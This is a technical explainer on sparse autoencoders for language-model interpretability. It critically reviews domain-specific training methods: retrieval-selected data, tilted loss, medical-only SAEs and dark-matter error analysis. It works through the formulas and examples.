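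The threshold is approximate. Templeton and colleagues measured it on SAEs with at least a million latents, using concepts with single-word names, and the chance of getting a latent doesn't jump from zero to one at that point. The calculation is more useful for seeing how SAE width trades off against the domain's share of the training data than for choosing an exact data mixture.

Adding domain data makes concepts outside the domain less frequent, so some can lose their latents. A topic that appears on 4 in 10⁵ web tokens, and never in the domain, is above the threshold in a corpus of web text alone. At a domain share of 31%, its frequency drops to about 2.8 in 10⁵, which is below the threshold. Anthropic has tried oversampling text from a chosen domain, and other researchers use a tilted objective, which gives more weight to examples with high loss.

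Reweighting the text can't create features that the model lacks. In the formula, a feature that the model doesn't represent has a strength of zero, so a latent for it saves nothing, however often the feature occurs. If a general language model doesn't distinguish two rare diseases at the layer under study, an SAE won't find that distinction even when trained on thousands of case reports about them. It may still learn latents for words that happen to differ between the two sets of reports, and a researcher could mistake those for latents about the diseases.

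An SAE trained only on medical text still uses latents for grammar and formatting. Medical text is full of commas, plurals, negations and numbered lists, and the SAE has to reconstruct the parts of the activations that represent them. If a grammatical feature appears on 5% of medical tokens and a disease on 0.01%, and both are equally strong when present, a latent for the grammatical feature reduces the average reconstruction error 500 times as much. Restricting the text to medicine mainly frees latents that would otherwise represent subjects such as cooking and football.

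### When extra width goes to common features

The features discussed so far each need at most one latent, but a feature manifold, which is a feature that varies in several dimensions, can occupy more. For example, the days of the week might lie on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. The circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. Dividing it so finely may not help anyone understand the model.

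This could leave fewer latents for rare features. Michaud and colleagues modelled the competition by adapting Ari Brill's theory of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assume that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α means that frequencies fall off faster. They also assume that the loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β when it has n latents, so a small β means that extra latents keep bringing small gains for a long time. The best allocation equalises the saving from one more latent across features, which gives

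$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

If the exponent α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the SAE's width N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because more and more of the new latents go to features that the SAE already covers. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE ten times as wide covers only about 5.4 times as many features.

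A single manifold can cause this. In one of their simulations, only the most common feature was a manifold, and every other feature needed just one latent. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Almost all of the remaining latents represented the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs. They tried to estimate α from how often latents fire in some Gemma Scope SAEs. The slopes of firing rate against rank on logarithmic axes were between −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope should equal −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is outside the range their model covers. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about which case applies.

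The shape of the manifolds matters more. For artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When they also varied how strongly the feature was present, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. They regard this levelling off as probably the strongest argument that manifolds aren't a serious problem in practice.

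They also looked in Gemma Scope for latents that point in almost the same direction, since latents that tile a low-dimensional manifold should be this close to their neighbours. They found few. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means identical directions), but in the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were all dead. This makes extreme tiling less likely, at least in the SAEs they checked.

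Even without extreme tiling, wider SAEs use only some of their extra latents for new concepts. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, one San Francisco latent in the narrowest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the widest. The two wider SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no close counterpart in the narrowest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also found that some latents from larger SAEs added new information, while others were finer versions of latents in smaller ones. It tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different widths and measuring the effect on reconstruction.

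Widening an SAE therefore may not give a particular rare concept a latent. Training on domain text makes the concept more frequent, but it can do the same for common features that take up many latents. Suppose drug doses form a manifold with β = 0.1 and are ten times as frequent in medical text as in web text. The formula then increases their number of latents about eightfold relative to a similar feature whose frequency hasn't changed. Some of the latents no longer needed for cooking and football could go to finer divisions of dosage instead of rare diseases.

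## Choosing the training data by retrieval

A researcher who wants to add text on a rare topic to an SAE's training data may have only a few pages of it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a sample of about that size, search a large corpus for similar passages, and finetune a general SAE on the results. They call this a Specialized SAE, but "retrieval-trained SAE" is a more exact name, because it differs from a general SAE only in the text used for finetuning.

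Choosing the training data by retrieval is meant to give an SAE latents for rare concepts without widening it. According to the capacity argument, this should work if retrieval makes those concepts common enough in the training text.

### From a seed set to a finetuned SAE

The researcher's sample is called the seed set. For a physics experiment, Muhamed and colleagues took a seed set of 9,200 tokens from physics papers, perhaps the length of one article. They used it as a search query and retrieved 13.9 million tokens, about 1,500 times as much text.

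Their method is to search the language model's own pretraining corpus, but for physics they searched OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web pages. The general SAE had also been trained on OpenWebText, so the finetuning data came from the same source but had a much higher concentration of physics.

Finetuning then continues training the general SAE with the same loss. This saves compute because the general SAE already has latents for grammar, punctuation and other features that physics text shares with other web text. The experiments took less than 12 hours on four GPUs.

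### Searching by words, meaning and gradients

Muhamed and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the text. The simplest is BM25, a standard search formula that compares words. For a query q and a document d, the score is

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f_{w,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{w,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

Here f is how many times the word w appears in the document, IDF(w) is larger for words that are rare in the corpus, and |d|/ℓ̄ is the document's length relative to the average. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls the correction for length. With k₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word counts as 1 and ten occurrences as only 1.96. If "quark" and "gluon" are equally rare, a page that mentions each once would narrowly outrank one that repeats "quark" ten times.

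BM25 can miss a passage that covers the same subject in different words, such as "particles of light" where the seed set has "photons". Dense retrieval is meant to avoid this by comparing meanings. A neural network turns the query and each document into vectors, and the search ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's. Muhamed and colleagues use a network called Contriever, which is trained without labelled searches. *IR Models and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) explains that this training relies on every document being distinctive in some way. Each matching pair is made from a single document, for instance from two extracts, and the training adjusts the network so that their vectors become more similar to each other and less similar to those of other documents.

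*Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) compared Contriever with BM25 on a benchmark of search tasks from many fields. BM25 did better on a measure that emphasises the very first results, but Contriever was competitive at getting relevant documents into the first 100 results on all but two datasets. The order of the first few results matters little when collecting millions of tokens for training, so Contriever's weakness is less important here. However, one of the two exceptions was a collection about COVID-19, which is a reason for caution with specialised subjects.

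The remaining method, TracIn, uses the SAE itself to judge which passages would be useful. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed it to estimate how much a training example had influenced a model's prediction. Muhamed and colleagues use it to estimate which passages would most improve the SAE on the seed set. Suppose the SAE has weights w and takes one training step on a passage z, with learning rate η, which changes the weights to w′. The loss on the seed set z′ then changes by approximately

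$$L_{w'}(z')-L_w(z')\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_w(z)\cdot\nabla L_w(z')$$

The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the loss changes as each weight increases. If the gradients for a passage and the seed set have a positive dot product, a training step on the passage should also lower the loss on the seed set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains this for test examples in general.

Suppose a toy SAE has two weights, the seed set's gradient is (1, 3), and a passage's gradient is (2, 1). The dot product of the gradients is 5, so one training step on the passage with a learning rate of 0.01 should lower the seed loss by about 0.05. A passage with gradient (3, −1) has a dot product of 0 with the seed gradient, so training on it shouldn't lower the seed loss, even if the passage is about physics.

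Passages with unusually large gradients can distort the ranking. In this example, a passage with gradient (10, 0) scores 10, twice as much as (2, 1), even though its direction is less similar to that of the seed set's gradient. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes this problem and a remedy, which is to use cosine similarity instead of the dot product. The passage with gradient (10, 0) would then score 0.32, and the one with (2, 1) would score 0.71. Muhamed and colleagues use the plain dot product, so their ranking may favour passages that the SAE reconstructs badly for reasons unrelated to physics.

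The usual version of TracIn adds up dot products from several points in training. Muhamed and colleagues compute them only for the general SAE before finetuning, so the scores become less accurate as finetuning changes the weights. They use BM25 or Contriever to cut the corpus to 1% of its size before computing gradients, then choose the 13.9 million tokens with the best TracIn scores.

### Results on physics and toxic text

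The physics experiment used Gemma 2B, a first-generation model (not Gemma 2 2B), and a general SAE with 16,384 latents for its layer-12 activations. Muhamed and colleagues finetuned this SAE on each selection of text for 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens. That is about 4.1 million tokens, less than a third of what they had retrieved. The baseline was the same SAE finetuned on unselected OpenWebText. The language model, starting SAE and test text were the same throughout, so this is a fairly clean test of the choice of training text.

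They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured perplexity, which rises as the model's next-token predictions get worse. They repeated this with eight sparsity penalties and compared the resulting curves for L0 from 60 to 140, averaging three training runs. One test set held 4.8 million tokens of physics papers from the same collection as the seed set. The other held 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions, to test whether an SAE had learned about physics or only about the layout of papers.

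A second experiment used toxic text, with a seed set of 4,072 tokens that retrieval expanded to 5.25 million. The table ranks the methods from best to worst by perplexity on text from the same collection as the seed set.

| Rank | Physics papers | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contriever with TracIn; BM25 with TracIn (about equal) | Contriever with TracIn |
| 2 | Contriever | Contriever |
| 3 | BM25 | BM25 with TracIn |
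| 4 | Unselected web text | BM25 |
| 5 | | Unselected web text |

Every method of selecting text worked better than using unselected text. Adding TracIn to Contriever improved results only slightly, so Contriever alone may be good enough for anyone who wants to avoid computing gradients.

BM25 did much worse on the physics questions than on the papers. So did SAEs trained repeatedly on the seed set, which improved on the papers but got worse on the questions. The physics seed set fills little more than two training batches, so any longer run repeats the same sentences, and the SAE can fit their particular wording and layout. Retrieval adds variety, so it is useful even when the seed set is a perfect example of the domain.

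These results show that a retrieval-trained SAE preserves more of the information the model uses to predict physics text, but not that it has learned rare concepts. Rare concepts contribute very little to the average loss, so much of the improvement could come from equations, citations and other features common in physics papers.

### Rare tokens as a stand-in for rare concepts

To look at rare concepts more directly, Muhamed and colleagues use the logit lens. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent would promote if its direction went straight to the output. The researchers record the top ten tokens for each latent, group the tokens in the test text by frequency, and calculate the share of each group that appears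 in at least one latent's top ten.

At an L0 of 100, the SAE finetuned on text that Contriever selected covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than the SAE finetuned on unselected text. Many of the rare tokens it covered were physics terms. The results for toxic text were similar.

However, a concept can be rare even when its tokens are common. "Dark matter" is a rare subject made of two common words, and a rare surname may consist of several tokens that each appear in many other names. The logit lens also shows what a latent promotes, which can differ from what makes it fire. For example, a latent that fires in discussions of superconductors might promote "temperature". Layer 12 is also not Gemma 2B's last layer, so later layers can change a latent's effect before it reaches the output.

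Even a random direction has ten top tokens. The lists for 16,384 latents contain 163,840 tokens, counting repeats, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000. If the top tokens of 16,384 random directions were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, they would cover about 47% of it, even though the directions represented nothing. Comparing two SAEs of equal width is more informative than looking at the coverage of either one, but a baseline of random directions would make the comparison easier to interpret.

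### Tilting the loss towards badly reconstructed text

Retrieved physics text has common and rare concepts of its own, and ordinary training still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also try tilted empirical risk minimisation, a method from Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*. It replaces the average of the losses L₁, …, L_N with

$$\tilde L(t)=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

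The number t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss. In training, the gradient from item i gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

Suppose a batch has four items with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Averaging them gives a loss of 2, and each item's gradient has a weight of 25%. At a tilt of 1, the tilted loss is about 3.67, and the item with a loss of 5 gets about 95% of the weight. The SAE then improves mainly on that item, even if its losses on the other three rise slightly.

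Muhamed and colleagues use much larger tilts, 500 and 10⁹. At a tilt of 500, an item whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few items, or even one, can determine a whole training step. The two tilts produced overlapping token-coverage curves on the toxic text, as expected if both come close to minimising the largest loss in each batch.

A positive tilt favours items with high losses, but a garbled web page can have a high loss without containing a rare concept. Li and colleagues used a negative tilt to reduce the influence of noisy examples. In a test on predicting the activity of chemical compounds, with 80% of the training targets replaced by noise, a tilt of −2 gave an error of 1.68, compared with 4.74 for ordinary training. A large positive tilt gives noisy examples more influence, so it needs cleaner text than ordinary training does.

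Muhamed and colleagues first tested tilting on a million-parameter model run on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The tilted SAE reconstructed rare tokens better than an ordinary SAE, but its average error was slightly higher. Its decoder directions were also more spread out. Accounting for them took 40 principal components, which are the main directions of variation, compared with 21 for the ordinary SAE.

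Some latents in the tilted SAE became narrower and others broader. One fired only on "an" where it introduced something new in a story. Another's explanation was, roughly, children's stories and simple narratives, which describes everything in TinyStories. Both SAEs had only 64 latents, and a quarter of them (16) were active on a typical token, compared with about 0.6% in the physics SAEs at an L0 of 100. The result may therefore not carry over to SAEs of ordinary size.

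Muhamed and colleagues describe the effect as a trade-off between precision and recall. A tilted SAE tends to miss fewer rare concepts than an ordinary one, but its latents are less specific, which makes them worse for changing one behaviour without affecting others. They suggest using a tilted SAE as an alarm, where researchers would tag latents associated with rare dangerous concepts and look more closely when one activates strongly. They infer the trade-off from reconstruction errors and the range of text on which latents fire. A test on labelled examples of rare concepts would show more directly how many examples the alarm catches and how often it goes off wrongly.

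Muhamed and colleagues then applied tilting to the physics SAEs. At an L0 between 85 and 100, perplexity was about as good as without tilting, but outside that range the reconstructions were worse. Rare tokens also made up a larger share of the tokens the latents covered. But they scaled each SAE's total coverage to 1 before comparing, so this result concerns only how coverage divides between common and rare tokens. An SAE could improve by this measure while covering fewer tokens overall.

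### Interpretability scores

Muhamed and colleagues used the detection test described earlier to check whether a retrieval-trained SAE's latents were also easier to understand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each explanation from the ten passages that activated a latent most strongly. It then used the explanation to predict which of ten other passages activated the latent, half of which did.

Without tilting, the retrieval-trained SAE had lower perplexity than the baseline, but its explanations were no better at predicting activations. With tilting, the explanations were better than those for both the untilted SAE and the baseline. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that ordinary finetuning produces fine-grained latents that are hard to describe, while tilting produces coarser ones that are easier to describe. If so, the higher score partly reflects broad latents, which may not suit someone looking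 for a specific rare concept.

The published sample explanations include few physics concepts. Latent 0 responds to the digit 0 in scientific references, and latent 9 to commas in technical writing, in all three SAEs (the general one, the ordinary retrieval-trained one and the tilted one). Finetuning changed latent 7 more, from punctuation to the word "by" before a variable or label. These are only a few latents, but they fit with other evidence that finetuning can leave latents almost unchanged.

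Muhamed and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why tilting should make latents more interpretable. They measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to record which latents are active. Recording a latent that is active with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per item. They imagine 900 items in a common group and 100 in a rare one, and assume that tilting raises p from 0.10 to 0.12 in the common group and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 in the rare group. By their calculation, this saves 25.2 bits per latent.

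That calculation incorrectly uses 0.031 bits for the difference between H(0.10) and H(0.12), which is about 0.060 bits. With the correct value, the common group needs 54.3 more bits and the rare group 53.1 fewer, so tilting makes the description slightly longer. Other numbers could still produce a saving, but the argument starts by assuming the change in activation probabilities, so it gives little independent support for the measured scores.

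### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The most practical test measures whether a retrieval-trained SAE helps correct a biased classifier. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a dataset of online biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get the right answer from gender alone. The researchers tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

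They then used SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues that finds the latents contributing to the classifier's decisions and switches off those that are irrelevant to the task. The SAEs covered several parts of every layer, and each SAE had 32,768 latents. To make the retrieval-trained versions, Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies as the seed set, retrieved 8 million tokens from the Pile, and finetuned all the SAEs on those tokens.

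In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. "Retrained" means the classifier was trained again after the latents were switched off.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
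| Switching off neurons instead of latents | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| General SAE | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Retrieval-trained SAE | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General SAE, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Retrieval-trained SAE, retrained | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| General SAE, one-eighth width | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Retrieval-trained SAE, one-eighth width | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |
| General SAE, one-eighth width, retrained | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
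| Retrieval-trained SAE, one-eighth width, retrained | 93.2% | 52.1% | 88.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retrieval training raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier shrank the gap to half a point, which is small enough to be noise. Retraining only requires refitting a simple linear classifier, so someone who can do that gains little from the SAE trained on retrieved data.

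The comparison also has a weaker baseline than the physics experiment. Muhamed and colleagues specify in the version published at the NAACL conference in 2025 that they measured the gain against the pretrained general SAE, which had no extra finetuning. Finetuning on another 8 million tokens of any text might have produced some of the improvement. The retrieval-trained SAE also activated more latents, 908 compared with 602 at the same threshold. If it was less sparse on the biographies, it may have reconstructed them better for that reason alone.

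The effect is larger at one-eighth width and persists after retraining. But the narrow general SAE was the first 4,096 latents of the full one, with the rest deleted. The other version started from the same latents but was then finetuned, which could repair the damage from the deletion. A fairer test would also finetune the general SAE on ordinary text after the deletion.

Muhamed and colleagues also chose which latents to switch off by measuring their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set, which requires gender labels. SHIFT is meant for cases without such data, where a person judges the latents from examples. The accuracies are therefore closer to what SHIFT could achieve with ideal choices than to what a researcher would get in practice.

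Also, the concepts in this test are common in ordinary text. The additional latents that affected the classifier responded to gendered pronouns and names, and to professions such as nursing. The experiment is evidence that finetuning on similar text can make an SAE more useful for a particular task, but it is weaker evidence that retrieval recovers rare concepts.

### What the seed set leaves out

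Muhamed and colleagues call their method unsupervised, and it requires no labels, but the researcher still guides it by choosing the seed set, which requires knowing roughly what to look for. If a physics seed set consisted mostly of astronomy, retrieval would return little text about semiconductors, and the SAE would be no more likely to learn latents for them than it would without retrieval. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed set could cause the SAE to miss concepts or inherit biases, and they leave it to future work to measure how much the results vary between seed sets.

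Retrieval also works best for features that correspond to a topic. Suppose a researcher wants a latent for false statements and uses false claims about geography as the seed set. BM25 and Contriever would mostly find other text about geography, whether true or false. TracIn might do better because it uses the SAE's gradients, but it can only rerank passages that BM25 or Contriever has retrieved.

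No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments.

### Newer ways to select data

Researchers can also select individual activations instead of documents, without needing a seed set. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. It tests both methods on three language models and four types of SAE, keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from ordinary web text.

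Farthest-point sampling led to higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of the comparisons. Random selection gave better reconstructions, and usually did better in tests of whether switching off latents changes only the intended behaviour. Farthest-point sampling also favoured unusually large activations. When the researchers kept 1% of Gemma 2 2B's activations, those it selected were 29% longer on average than the full set, while random selection left the average unchanged.

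This is similar to the result for tilting, which also shifts training towards unusual activations and raises interpretability scores. The higher score does not show in either case that an SAE has found more rare concepts, because an activation can be far from the others either because it represents something rare or because it is large.

A method from image recognition tries to separate rare but meaningful examples from isolated oddities. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, use an SAE's latents to choose images for training other models, the reverse of what Muhamed and colleagues do. They add images one at a time, aiming to maximise

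$$F(S)=\sum_c \log\left(1+\sum_{i\in S}x_{i,c}\right)$$

where x_{i,c} is how strongly latent c fires on image i and S is the set chosen so far. The logarithm makes each further example of a concept worth less. Adding one unit of activation to a latent that has none yet raises the total by 0.69, but adding it to a latent that already has 99 raises it by only 0.01. To avoid filling the set with oddities, they also give an image credit for concepts that occur in similar images.

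A classifier trained on the 10% of images that this method selected from a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 61.0% for the best competing method and 52.3% for random selection. Zhang and colleagues also found that overemphasizing rare concepts can reduce accuracy when the task depends on common ones. They didn't test SAE training, but the same rule for counting support from similar examples could be tried on retrieved text. Tilting has no comparable protection against noise there.

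## Training from scratch on a single domain

Muhamed and colleagues started from a general SAE, so their finished SAEs still contained latents learned from ordinary web text. O'Neill and colleagues instead trained SAEs from random weights on medical questions alone. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope and concluded that the field may need to question general-purpose SAEs altogether.

### The medical SAEs and their counterparts

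About 94% of the 195,000 training examples come from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Another 10,200 come from US licensing exams. The remaining 1,160 are either college and professional test questions, or research questions paired with abstracts. Each example is a single string containing the question, any answer options, the correct answer and sometimes an explanation. The corpus contains no patient records and hardly any research papers.

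O'Neill and colleagues ran this text through Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and collected the activations at layer 20, which is near the end of the smaller model and about halfway through the larger one. For the smaller model they trained SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents. For the larger one they used every power of two from 16,384 to 1,048,576, with target L0 values that rose with width from 20 to about 650. Gemma Scope has a general SAE of the same width at the same layer for each of these medical SAEs.

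However, the medical and general SAEs differ in more than their subject, so a difference in scores could also come from the amount of training data or the sparsity penalty. The medical SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens and Gemma Scope's on 4 to 16 billion. Gemma Scope's loss adds a fixed penalty for each active latent, while the medical SAEs' loss penalises the squared distance from a target L0.

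At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope. O'Neill and colleagues don't specify whether this difference is in percentage points or relative to Gemma Scope's score. If a general SAE explained 70%, the medical SAE would explain 85–90% if they mean percentage points, or about 81–84% if they mean a relative increase. Loss recovered was also consistently higher, but O'Neill and colleagues don't say by how much.

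They then had GPT-4o-mini explain the latents and tested the explanations. The table shows some of the latents they chose as clinically relevant, with F1 scores for how well each explanation predicted where the latent fired.

| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | "Used" and its variations | 0.99 |
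| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Atria and ventricles of the heart | 0.93 | Averages and other statistical measures | 0.97 |
| Catalase, an enzyme used to tell bacteria apart | 0.91 | Blocking and obstruction | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the ear | 0.91 | Medical images and imaging | 0.91 |

The medical SAE's latents are clearly more useful to someone studying medicine, but not all of those listed are about medicine. One responds to negation and another to conjunctions and prepositions, as the capacity argument predicts for any SAE trained on English. A third, labelled "lapse feature", fires on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, so it may be responding to the letters "lapse".

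### Which text the reconstruction scores come from

O'Neill and colleagues don't name the text on which they measured explained variance and loss recovered. It was probably the medical dataset, because they used 49 million tokens of it for the interpretability scores. If so, the comparison favours the medical SAEs, because they were trained on that dataset and Gemma Scope wasn't. They also don't describe a held-out portion, and training on 49 million of roughly 50 million tokens leaves little room for one. Memorisation is probably a smaller problem than the unequal comparison, though, since each question appeared only about once in training.

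If Gemma Scope's scores came from general text instead, the comparison is between scores on different kinds of text. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) gives some idea of how much this could matter. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, using the same settings for web text, mathematical text and Python code, and scored each on unseen text of its own kind. Explained variance was 68.0% for web text, 66.7% for mathematics and 71.6% for Python. A narrow domain therefore isn't always easier to reconstruct than web text, and scores can differ by about five points even when every SAE is tested on its own kind of text.

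Those differences are smaller than the reported medical gain, but exam questions in a fixed layout could be easier than any of the three. The layout may account for some of the gain, because Gemma Scope wasn't trained specifically on text in that layout. For example, if a general SAE with a fixed L0 of 20 needed three latents to represent "this is a multiple-choice medical question", it would have 17 left on each token for everything else. The medical SAE's bias can absorb that constant part, which leaves all 20 for what varies between questions.

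The marker at the start of each text could also inflate the gain, because its activation is unusually large and Lieberum and colleagues left it out of training. If that activation were 30 times as long as a typical one, it would account for almost half of the total squared length in a 1,024-token passage. An SAE that had never trained on it could then score badly because of that token alone. O'Neill and colleagues mention dropping early tokens, which would remove the marker, but they do so when describing their analysis of reconstruction errors. It is unclear whether the explained-variance curves use the same filter.

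A fairer experiment would train a second set of SAEs on 49 million tokens of web text with the same code, then test both sets on held-out medical questions and held-out web text to measure how much each gains from being tested on text like its training data. A third test set, such as clinical notes, would help separate gains on medical text in general from gains on exam questions, much as Muhamed and colleagues used physics questions alongside physics papers. Without such tests, we can't tell how much of the 15–20% gain comes from better medical latents and how much from the usual advantage of testing an SAE on its training distribution.

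### Are the medical latents easier to interpret?

O'Neill and colleagues report that the medical latents also get higher automated interpretability scores. But they compared a medical SAE with about 65,000 latents to a Gemma Scope SAE with about 32,000. Wider SAEs tend to have narrower latents, and a latent for one disease is easier to describe than one for a mixture of diseases. They could have compared SAEs of the same width, because Gemma Scope includes a 65,000-latent SAE at that layer and they had trained a 32,000-latent medical one.

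In the published examples, the ten medical latents have a mean F1 of 0.949 and the nine general ones a mean of 0.950. The similar scores are unsurprising, since an explanation like "the word 'often'" is about as easy to check as any explanation can be. The two sets differ in what their latents are about, but nine examples can't show that this difference holds for the whole dictionary, because a general SAE could have a latent for mononucleosis as well as one for "often". Establishing that would require counting how many of Gemma Scope's latents are medical.

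The test is also easy for specific medical latents, because it mixes passages that activate the latent with randomly chosen ones that don't. Few random exam questions concern mononucleosis, so an explanation of "infectious mononucleosis" could get a perfect score even if the latent fired only on one blood test for the disease. Passages about similar infections would make the test harder.

These scores leave out very rare concepts. O'Neill and colleagues scored at most 1,000 latents, all with at least 250 activating examples. They cut the 49 million tokens into passages of 256 tokens, so if each example is a separate passage, a latent had to fire in at least about 1 in 770 passages to qualify. A disease that came up in 100 of the questions would probably not reach that threshold. The scores therefore provide little evidence about the concepts for which domain training should help most.

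Even good scores for reconstruction and interpretability would not show how much the medical SAEs had learned. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on interpretability. They chose that baseline after noticing that training loss levels off early while the decoder directions stay close to their random starting points. This is more of a concern when training runs are short. Training another medical SAE with its decoder frozen at random values would test for the problem and take little compute.

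### Testing for dark matter

O'Neill and colleagues also present evidence about dark matter, the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They use a test from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) to separate errors that look like missing features from other errors.

Let the SAE's error be **e** = **x** − **x̂**. The test fits a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation as well as any linear map can:

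$$B=\arg\min_{B'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|B'\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{e}\|_2^2$$

When an SAE is missing a feature, its error can be a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation contains three features in perpendicular directions, with strengths (3, 1, 2), and the SAE has learned only the first two. It reconstructs (3, 1, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 2). A matrix that keeps the third number and sets the others to zero predicts this error exactly, and the same matrix works for every other activation.

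Now suppose the SAE has a latent for the second feature, but the latent only fires when the strength is above 1.5. The error is 1 at a strength of 1 and 0 at a strength of 2. No linear rule that also gives zero error when the feature is absent can fit both of these errors. The error comes from the latent's threshold, so adding another feature to the dictionary isn't the obvious remedy.

The last step adds the predicted error to the reconstruction and measures how much variance is still unexplained:

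$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=1-R^2(\mathbf{x},\;\hat{\mathbf{x}}+B\mathbf{x})$$

R² is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for. FVU, the "fraction of variance unexplained", is a share of the activation's total variance, not of the error.

Engels and colleagues applied the test to Gemma Scope and to a suite of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations from the Pile, fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of them and scored them on the rest. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The linear part of the error shrank as SAEs got wider. But at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across large changes in width for a given L0, so wider SAEs may never remove it.

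To test whether the two parts differed, they trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences support the idea that the linear part contains more unlearned features, but they don't show that the linear part consists entirely of such features or that the nonlinear part contains none.

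### What the test found for medicine

O'Neill and colleagues report that a linear map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, and that the medical SAEs had a higher nonlinear fraction. They take this to mean that the medical SAEs had learned most of the domain's linear features, so the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear.

If U is the share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained and ℓ is the share of that error a linear map predicts, the nonlinear fraction is U(1 − ℓ). This fraction can be higher even when the total error, U, is smaller, but only if ℓ is also smaller by enough to outweigh the drop in U. The numbers in this table are made up to show how the claims can be consistent.

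| | General SAE | Medical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, U | 30% | 12% |
| Linearly predictable share of the error, ℓ | 70% | 20% |
| Nonlinear fraction, U(1 − ℓ) | 9.0% | 9.6% |

In this example, the medical SAE's total error is less than half as large as the general SAE's, yet its nonlinear part is slightly larger. This requires the general SAE's error to be mostly linear. Engels and colleagues found that error split evenly between linear and nonlinear parts for the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60. In that case, a general SAE with 30% unexplained variance would have a nonlinear fraction of 15%, which is more than the entire error of a medical SAE with 12% unexplained variance. The reported results might still be consistent at the widths and L0 values that O'Neill and colleagues plotted, but that depends on numbers they don't state in the text.

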